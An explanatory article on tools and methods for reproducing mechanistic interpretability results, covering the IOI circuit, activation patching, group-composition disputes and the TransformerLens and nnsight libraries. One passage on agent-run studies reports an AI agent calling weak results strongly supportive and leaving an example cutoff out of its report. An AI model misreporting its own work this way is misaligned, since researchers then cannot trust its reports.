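# Shared Tools and Public Artifacts for Reproducing Mechanistic Interpretability Results

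## What a circuit finding is and what is needed to check one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A typical result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, produces one particular behaviour.

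A circuit finding is an experimental claim, so other people should be able to check it. They need the same model, a way to read and change the numbers inside it, and enough detail to rerun the experiment. Since 2022, a handful of open software libraries and public collections have made much of this available to anyone with a modest computer.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, tends to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. John is the subject, and Mary, who gets the flowers, is the indirect object.

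The model first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are one token, including the space in front, so "Mary" with and without a leading space are different tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Any vector the model computes at one point in this process is called an activation.

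GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two parts. The first part consists of 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, reads from the stream there in proportion to the weights, and writes the result at the current position. The weights are the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention heads can therefore carry information about "Mary" to the final word "for", where the model makes its prediction.

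After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook that works through IOI, a similar sentence about a bottle of milk yields a logit of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely (70% against 4.5%). Most IOI work uses this logit difference as its measure.

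### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of this task. According to the paper, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The paper sorted the heads into seven types. By convention, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Type of head | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
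|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the "and" after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that "and", which also marks the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "for", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
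| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "for", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "for", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over some of the copying when the name movers are missing |

Even the size of the circuit differs slightly between the published versions of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The conference abstract reports 28 heads, while the list in the preprint's appendix adds up to 26.

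Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits. Their main technique was path patching: they took a head's output from a run on a different prompt and let it affect only one chosen later component, leaving the other heads as they were. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because replacing their direct contribution to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. In a separate test, the name fed into a name mover was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues then repeated the search one step further back and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching those shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

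The evidence is weaker for the earlier parts of the circuit. The researchers did not have time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce the position information that the S-inhibition heads use. They also did not study the MLPs. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so "26 heads" means 26 heads with all the MLPs still running.

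Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once and were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads had made up for the loss. A researcher who tested the name movers only by removing them could have concluded that they hardly matter.

### The four parts of a finding

A circuit finding consists of a behaviour, a set of prompts, a set of components, and an intervention with a score. Someone who changes any of these is testing a somewhat different claim, and it is easy to do this by accident.

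Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour over 100,000 prompts and found that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. This figure is probably lower because ranking the correct name above the whole vocabulary is much harder than ranking it above one other name, though the prompts may differ too. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

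They made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with words from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. They used each template with the two names in both orders. Every filled-in word is a single token, so positions line up across prompts. GPT-2 small's performance depends on this narrow setting. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

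The circuit's components are attention heads at particular token positions, and it contains 1.1% of all such head-position pairs. A researcher who keeps the same 26 heads active at every position has a larger circuit than the published one. Checking the finding also requires knowing which intervention was used. Nearly all the causal evidence comes from activation patching and ablation.

### Activation patching and ablation, step by step

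Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the minimal experiment as two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to logits. On the example sentence it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and save its activations.
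2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs only in the second clause: "Mary bought flowers for". The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one, for instance the residual stream entering layer 5 at the position of the repeated name. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. See how far the logit difference (Mary minus John) has moved back towards its clean value.

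To put the result on a common scale, researchers often compute

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a logit difference. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and one means that it restored the clean behaviour completely.

The TransformerLens notebook does this with eight prompts in four mirrored pairs, for which the clean average is 3.55 and the corrupted average is −3.55. It patches the residual stream at every combination of 12 layers and 15 positions, which takes 180 runs. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name matters, and patching there recovers nearly all of the difference between the two averages. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position. Wang and colleagues located their S-inhibition heads in those same layers, so the two analyses agree, although the notebook's author already knew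 the published answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching only detects components that process the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so a head that helps the model predict a name rather than some other kind of word would not show up. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones detects more components.

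The direction of patching also matters. The steps above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows what the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who only corrupts heads in a clean run would miss both. If the job takes both heads, restoring one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who only restores heads in a corrupted run would miss them.

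Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, an average, noise or a value from another input. In the last case, ablation and patching are the same operation. Wang and colleagues used averages to test their whole circuit. They first ran the model on prompts with three unrelated names, like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" (an example from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). For each template, they averaged each head's output at each position. Then they ran the IOI prompts and replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average. This keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, such as grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

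Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This figure measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for this exact list of heads than it may seem, because a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09. They concluded that their explanation was incomplete.

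### Features as components

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises a common hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is a feature. A transcoder is a similar dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. Circuits can then consist of features instead of heads, and checking such a circuit requires the same dictionary as well as the same model.

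### What a second researcher needs

- Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Hugging Face, a company founded in 2016, hosts them for GPT-2 and most other open models.
- A way to reach activations. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, and it now loads more than 9,000 open models. A group led from Northeastern University built nnsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, present along with a shared service for running experiments on models too large for most researchers' own machines.
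- Dictionaries. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. It is a collection of SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained on the company's Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom and others released in 2024, loads and trains SAEs.
- A way to look features up. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them, in March 2024.
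- Prompts and experiment code. No central resource supplies these, so a second researcher depends on what the authors release. Wang and colleagues printed their templates and published their code in a repository called Easy-Transformer. That was also the original name of TransformerLens, as StefanHex mentions in an early tutorial for the library.

### Before the shared libraries

Researchers have long been able to do all of this by hand. PyTorch, which most of them use to write their models, lets a user attach a function called a hook to any module of a network. PyTorch calls the hook whenever that module runs and passes it the activation, which the hook can save or replace. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say researchers usually write custom hooks for each experiment. With a small model, this mostly makes the code untidy, but they argue that with a model spread over many machines it makes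 results hard to reproduce, because an outside group has to duplicate the whole computing environment before it can run the experiment.

Large laboratories built their own tools. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) described the one that Anthropic used for essentially all its interpretability work. A researcher started a server that held the model, attached functions to named points inside it, and read or overwrote the activations there. The code was only about 1,000 lines, but it depended heavily on Anthropic's other infrastructure. Anthropic published a description and offered to talk to other laboratories that wanted to build something similar, but this was of limited use to anyone working alone. When Nanda left Anthropic for independent research, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he writes in the TransformerLens documentation.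 He wrote that library in response, with an interface that borrows heavily from Garcon.

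## Reproduction, replication, robustness and generalisation

A second researcher with public weights and a public library can check a circuit finding in four main ways, which differ in how much of the original experiment is kept.

| Check | What the second researcher does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Runs the authors' code on the same model and data | The same numbers |
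| Replication | Writes independent code and runs it on the same model | The same finding |
| Robustness check | Keeps the model and the behaviour, but changes analysis settings that a competent researcher could have chosen differently | The same finding under the other settings |
| Generalisation test | Tries the finding on other prompts, datasets or models | The same finding there |

Other fields use these words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of definitions, quotes one author for whom "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls a result replicable if it holds on different data, and counts rewriting the code as a test of robustness. For interpretability, it makes more sense to treat rewriting the code as a separate check. The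 model is a fixed public file, so mistakes in the code are one of the main possible sources of error.

### Four checks on one attention head

Suppose a paper claims that head 8.2 of GPT-2 small closes brackets (an invented example). The paper uses 500 prompts, half with an unclosed round bracket and half with an unclosed square one. The model's logit for the right closing bracket is on average 3.0 higher than for the wrong one. Replacing the head's output with its average over all 500 prompts reduces this difference to 1.2.

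A researcher who downloads the code, runs it and gets 3.0 and 1.2 has reproduced the result. This shows that the published code and data produce the published numbers, but not that the code does what the paper describes. If a bug made the code overwrite head 8.3 instead, rerunning it would still give the same numbers. A failed reproduction is also weak evidence about the head, since a missing file or a newer library version can cause one.

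A researcher who writes new code and sees a drop from 3.0 to 1.3 has replicated the finding. A bug is then an unlikely explanation, because both programs would need similar bugs. If the new code shows no drop, either program could be wrong, or the paper may have left out a setting. Replication is also harder than reproduction. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of AI agents on published machine learning papers, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights, but only 12% of those without code.

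To check robustness, the researcher could replace the head's output with zero instead of an average, or measure probabilities instead of logits. If the effect survives, it does not depend on those choices. If it disappears, the authors can still say that the head matters under mean ablation, but they need a further argument that it closes brackets.

A generalisation test might use real Python files instead of templates, or a larger model. If the result holds, it supports a broader claim. A failure doesn't make the original result wrong, but it limits the claim to the original prompts or model. A researcher testing another model would have to look for any head that does this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

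These checks are best run one at a time. If someone rewrites the code, switches to Python files and ablates with zeros all at once, and then finds no effect, they will not know which change was responsible.

### Why shared tools might make findings checkable

The argument for shared tools needs four premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. A second researcher can take the same measurement. The objection is that the same name can refer to different numbers in two libraries, for example because one of them rewrites the model's weights on loading.
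2. The measurement depends only on settings the authors state. But authors may not know which settings matter, and some are library defaults that nobody thinks to mention.
3. The score reflects the circuit and not the method. In practice, a different ablation or a different way of comparing circuits can change the score while the model stays the same.
4. A result on one model and one prompt set supports the claim actually made. Papers often describe a mechanism in general terms after studying a single model on a narrow set of prompts.

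Public tools help most with the first premise. They help with the second if the authors also publish their code, which records settings that the paper omits. I don't expect them to help much with the other two, because with a good library, a misleading score is as easy to compute as an informative one.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives an example of how the third premise can fail. Sheng and Fu trained small transformers to predict the next step of simple logic proofs, then compared the ten top-scoring attention heads of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random, so much of the apparent similarity came from the fixed rule.

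Trott (2025) addresses the fourth premise in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which asks what it means for two models to have "the same" head. He studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network varied more. A claim about when they form therefore generalises better across these models than a claim about where they are. Trott measured only attention patterns, so he did not test whether the heads also have the same effect on the output.

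### Two explanations of the same small network

The dispute over group composition is a hard case because there were almost no obstacles to checking the claims. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always gives the same result as one of those 120. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the combined rearrangement *xy* from *x* and *y*. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can test them all, and they can also inspect every weight.

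Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(*x*) to each rearrangement *x* so that ρ(*x*)ρ(*y*) = ρ(*xy*). On their account, the network looks up ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹). The trace is largest for the right answer, where this matrix is the identity. In their main network, two such traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They also recovered the matrices ρ(*xy*) from the hidden layer. Removing the most important of these components raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8).

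*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture and task but argued for a different conclusion, that the networks use cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5". A typical neuron tests whether *xy* is in a particular coset by adding a number that depends on *x* to one that depends on *y*. The two numbers cancel exactly when *xy* is in that coset. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, the network can identify the answer. Across 228 networks, the values of most neurons hardly varied within a coset.

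Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account. They said the logits match the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both *xy* and *z*, and this count correlates with the trace. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case that tracks whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. For the most commonly learned 4 × 4 representation, the matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's response to *x* depends on where ρ(*x*) sends one of these vectors. It is therefore a combination of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neurons combine into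 circuits that give candidate *z* the score

$$-\sum_{u,v} u^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left[w^\top(u-v)\right]$$

where *u* and *v* run over the set of vectors, *w* is fixed, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *z* is the right answer, the matrix is the identity, and the product of *u* and *v* is largest when they are the same vector. The ReLU term is then zero, so the right answer avoids what would have been the largest penalties.

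To test this, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and nothing for about half. The one based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against the coset explanation, because the way they turned it into a program may have been too pessimistic. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits them with unifying the two explanations, but they claim only a step in that direction and say they understand roughly half of their networks.

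Better tools or more code would not have settled the dispute. Both earlier teams published their code, and Chughtai and colleagues used TransformerLens. Wu and colleagues found both teams' patterns in every network they examined, so the main disagreement was about which algorithm the patterns indicated. Interventions did not settle it either. Several by Stander and colleagues gave the results their coset explanation predicted, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where that explanation could not be true.

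The case also fits the definitions awkwardly. Stander and colleagues trained new networks, so strictly they ran a generalisation test rather than a replication, although the original claim was meant to cover such networks. More importantly, a finding could pass all four checks and still come with the wrong explanation. The fourth premise fails here because the measurements were sound but supported less than either paper concluded. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open their case for auditing with this dispute and attribute it to inconsistent methods, but incomplete explanations seem to have been the bigger problem.

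### Re-running studies by AI agents

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks interpretability studies by running their code. The researchers tested it on 30 studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half repeating known results such as the IOI circuit and half exploring open questions such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were repositories written by human researchers.

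The system uses a pass-or-fail checklist to assess whether the study is coherent and whether its results can be reproduced and generalise. To test reproduction, an agent repeats the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the report. Another agent then compares the two sets of results, allowing a deviation of 5%. The evaluation runs three times, and a study fails an item if it fails that item in any run.

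In seven of the 30 studies, the implementation did not match the plan. The same number failed to justify key choices or conclusions, and 80% did not properly report statistical uncertainty. One agent that repeated the IOI study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, but this figure overstates the problem. Some of the items concern redundant or irrelevant code, which doesn't affect whether a result comes out the same, and human judges agreed with the system on redundancy only 30–40% of the time. Counting an item as failed after one failure in three runs also raises the rate. Overall agreement with the human judges was above 80%, but the judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them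 reviewed each study.

In one study, an agent looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as its measure of the circuit's performance. MechEvalAgent found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three runs. The original code scored only the first 20 examples, a detail missing from the report, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset.

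By the strict definition, this result was not reproduced, since the number changed. But MechEvalAgent scored different data, so it did not really attempt to reproduce that number. Running the original code unchanged would probably have given 0.66 again and hidden the problem. The check was closer to a replication, and it arguably passed as one, because the circuits overlapped and the new score was slightly better. The clear failure was in the second premise, because the score depended on a setting that the original author, an AI agent, had not stated.

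A fixed 5% tolerance does not suit both kinds of check. Rerunning the same code on the same data should usually give much closer agreement. But with 20 examples, a correlation of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.13 if each example counts as one data point, so a change of 0.06 could easily be chance. The choice of criterion matters in other fields too. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen measures of success is used.

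MechEvalAgent could trace the discrepancy to the 20 examples only because it had the code. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead had agents test the central claim of each of 16 interpretability papers without seeing the paper or its code. Human experts gave the best system between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work, such as experimental design and data use. These scores measure how well the agents tested the claims, not how many of the claims held up.

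## Reading and changing activations: TransformerLens, nnsight and later libraries

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two dominant ways of accessing a transformer's activations. The first two versions of TransformerLens rewrote each model in code built for experiments, while nnsight wraps the original code. A rewritten model may behave differently from the original. Wrapping avoids the rewrite, but changes that other people make to the original code can affect the experiment. Since 2025, the two designs have converged on wrapping.

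### What a hook does

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. In GPT-2 small, each layer is a module that contains an attention module and an MLP module. PyTorch calls a forward hook after a module runs and before later modules use its output. The hook can save a copy of the output, and if it returns nothing, the run is unchanged. If it returns a value, PyTorch replaces the output with that value, and every later layer computes with it. A pre-hook can read or replace a module's input in the same way.

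Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They run the model on "The truth is the" with a pre-hook inside the MLP of layer 16 that sets three neurons to 10 at the last token. This makes the model invert the meaning and produce, for example, "lie" instead of "truth".

A hook stays attached until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook from one experiment also changes the next one. Hooks can access only the inputs and outputs of modules. In Hugging Face's GPT-2, the attention pattern is an intermediate value inside the attention module, so a plain hook cannot overwrite it. This makes the IOI circuit harder to check, because Wang and colleagues described most of its heads by what they attend to.

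### One implementation for every model

Hugging Face has separate code for each architecture, and the module names differ. For example, GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h` and Llama's are in `model.layers`. TransformerLens 1 and 2 instead used one class, HookedTransformer, to implement every model they supported. The library downloaded the original weights, rearranged them to fit this class, and ran the model with its own code.

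Because the developers wrote all of that code, they could put a hook point at any value they thought researchers would want, including values inside attention. In every supported model, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering layer 5, and `blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention patterns of the heads in layer 9. If a paper gives the model and the hook point, other users of the library can find the same activations. They can also try the same code on another model by changing the model's name in one line.

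The drawback was that someone had to write and check an implementation of every new architecture. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the biggest pain point of the first two versions. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept piling up. Researchers who wanted to test a finding on a newly released model often had to wait or write the implementation themselves.

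Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also be a bug, and a circuit found in the rewritten model might not exist in quite the same form in the original. Comparing the two models' logits catches many of these errors. It is a weaker check on internal activations, because TransformerLens 2 processed the weights on loading in a way that changes activations but not predictions.

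The conversion slows loading. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, while nnsight took 6.0 seconds. Once the model was loaded, patching took about a third of a second in both libraries.

### nnsight and the intervention graph

nnsight accepts any PyTorch model and leaves its code alone. The researcher opens a block that begins `with model.trace(prompt):` and writes ordinary Python inside it, as though the activations already existed. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the library does not execute these lines immediately. It first records them as an intervention graph.

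nnsight treats the model's computation as a graph with two kinds of node, values (such as activations) and operations (such as layers). Every edge joins a value to an operation. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph of the same kind. Edges called getters carry values from the model into the experiment's operations, and edges called setters carry the experiment's results back into the model's operations. For example, to patch an activation, a setter feeds the replacement to the next layer. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use an activation from layer 8 to change layer 5 in the same forward pass.

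A researcher can save this graph as a JSON text file and keep it under version control or send it to another computer. This helps reproduction by separating the experiment from the machinery that runs the model. The experiment still depends on the model's code, though. An instruction to change the output of `transformer.h[4]` only makes sense if the other researcher's copy of the model has a module with that name that returns the same thing.

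Later versions of *nnsight* work differently. NDIF's README for version 0.6.2 describes a system that captures the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs an activation and continues when a PyTorch hook delivers one. The code must therefore access activations in the order the model computes them. Accessing layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already run. Code from some older experiments may need reordering, but the library raises an error rather than returning a wrong number.

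### The same patch in both libraries

The patching experiment from the first section takes a few lines in either library. `clean` is the prompt ending "John bought flowers for", `corrupted` is the one ending "Mary bought flowers for", and `pos` is the position of the repeated name. In TransformerLens 2:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

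def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, pos] = cache[hook.name][:, pos]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
```

In the current version of nnsight:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(clean):
    saved = model.transformer.h[4].output.save()

with model.trace(corrupted):
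    model.transformer.h[4].output[:, pos] = saved[:, pos]
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Both programs patch the residual stream entering layer 5. The second program uses `h[4]` because that stream is the output of layer 4. The value of `pos` is 10 in the first program and 9 in the second because TransformerLens adds a BOS token before the prompt by default. Someone who copies 9 into the TransformerLens program will patch the comma before the name. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so the patch will have no effect.

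Individual attention heads are harder to access in nnsight than in TransformerLens. TransformerLens has a hook point where a layer's head outputs are indexed by head, so head 9.6 is entry 6 in layer 9. Hugging Face's GPT-2 joins the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers before the last step of the attention module. To study head 9.6 in nnsight, a researcher has to select positions 384 to 447 of that vector in layer 9, and the library would not flag a slice that belonged to a different head. The advantage of nnsight is that the measurement comes from the code most other people use to run the model.

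### When Llama and Qwen layers changed their output

In older versions of transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, a layer of Llama or Qwen (Alibaba's family of open models) returned a tuple, a short list of values. The activations were the first item, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. Dumas reports that since version 4.54, released in July 2025, these layers have returned the activations directly as a tensor, an array of numbers.

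The expression `output[0]` is still valid on a tensor, but it now indexes the first axis and so selects the first prompt in the batch. Suppose a researcher runs Llama-3.1-8B on eight prompts of 13 tokens each. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | The activations for all eight prompts | The activations for the first prompt only |
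| `output[0][:, 9]` | All 4,096 numbers at the tenth token of every prompt | The tenth of the 4,096 numbers at every token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, 9, :]` | The same as the row above | An error |

A patch written as in the second row used to copy 32,768 numbers and now copies 13. The logit difference will hardly change, so the researcher may conclude that this position does not matter. With one more colon in the selection, as in the third row, the program would have stopped.

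Ablation can fail in a way that is even harder to notice. Setting all of `output[0]` to zero used to ablate the layer for every prompt, but now ablates it only for the first. The code still works correctly on a single prompt, but on eight prompts the average effect is about an eighth of what it should be, which could easily pass for a real but weak result.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. He doesn't name any, so it is hard to tell how many published results it affected. Hugging Face's release notes for *transformers 4.54.0* list six breaking changes, but the new return type is not among them. Under "Refactors", the notes list the removal of code that handled optional outputs such as attention patterns, which probably caused the change. The change was harmless for most users because the model's final output stayed the same. TransformerLens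 2 was also unaffected because it ran its own layers.

GPT-2's layers have since changed in the same way. According to the README for nnsight 0.6.2, they return tuples, and users should take item 0. For version 0.8.4, published in November 2026, NDIF says that a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor, although its attention module still returns a tuple. Some researchers guard against this difference by having their hooks check whether they have received a tuple or a tensor.

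### nnterp and TransformerBridge

nnterp, which Dumas presented in November 2025, is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives Hugging Face's models common names. `model.layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and others, and it always gives the activations, whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor. The library also runs four tests each time it loads a model:

- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
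- Attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers does not break the order of cause and effect.

These tests caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get through. For example, the tests could pass even if the library confused a layer's attention output with its MLP output, because both have the right shape and changing either affects the logits. The nnterp documentation, however, says an architecture that hasn't been officially tested is "probably working correctly" if it loads.

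Access to attention patterns in nnterp is still fragile because it relies on finding a variable inside Hugging Face's code by name, and it can break if Hugging Face renames that variable. nnterp also has to switch the model to a slower attention implementation to expose the patterns. Four of the 26 model classes that Dumas lists did not yet have this feature, and Dumas lists access to the queries, keys and values inside attention as still missing.

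TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, also stopped rewriting models. Its new class, TransformerBridge, loads the Hugging Face model and connects it to the library through an adapter. The adapter describes where one architecture keeps its embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation modules, so the library can put its usual hook points on them. It also splits combined parts where necessary. For instance, GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in one step, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* explains how the bridge gives access to each separately.

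Writing an adapter takes much less work than reimplementing a model. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with about 200 models in version 2. The 9,000 include every model whose architecture has an adapter, and the developers have not checked all of them. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and verification date, and says that testing will continue. For new adapters, a verification suite compares the bridge's outputs with the original Hugging Face model's. The suite does not yet cover Mamba, a type of network without attention, which has separate tests.

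The new design removes the risk that TransformerLens users study a model slightly different from the original, but the library now depends more on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* describe the first major release of Transformers in five years, with 1,200 commits since the previous minor release and a section of backwards-incompatible changes. TransformerLens' commit log records the resulting fixes, including changes to how the library decodes tokens and handles models without a BOS token.

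Replicating a result in a second library is also a weaker check than it used to be. HookedTransformer and nnsight use separately written versions of the model, so comparing their results could reveal a mistake in either version. TransformerBridge, nnsight and nnterp all run Hugging Face's code, so comparing their results cannot reveal a mistake in that code. This seems acceptable for most purposes, since researchers usually want to explain the model as people run it.

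### Models too large for one machine

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that most studied weak models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Hardware is part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run. Few outsiders could check a finding about such a model, even with its weights and code.

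The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large open models loaded for many users at once. A researcher writes an nnsight experiment, tests it on a small model, and adds `remote=True` to run it on NDIF's machines. The server can compute a score such as the logit difference and return only that, which avoids sending large activations over the internet. Users cannot permanently alter the shared model, so one person's ablation does not affect another's run. In a test with 32 IOI prompts, sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay. For models with about 3 billion parameters or more, remote patching was faster than running the model on the researchers' own computing node.

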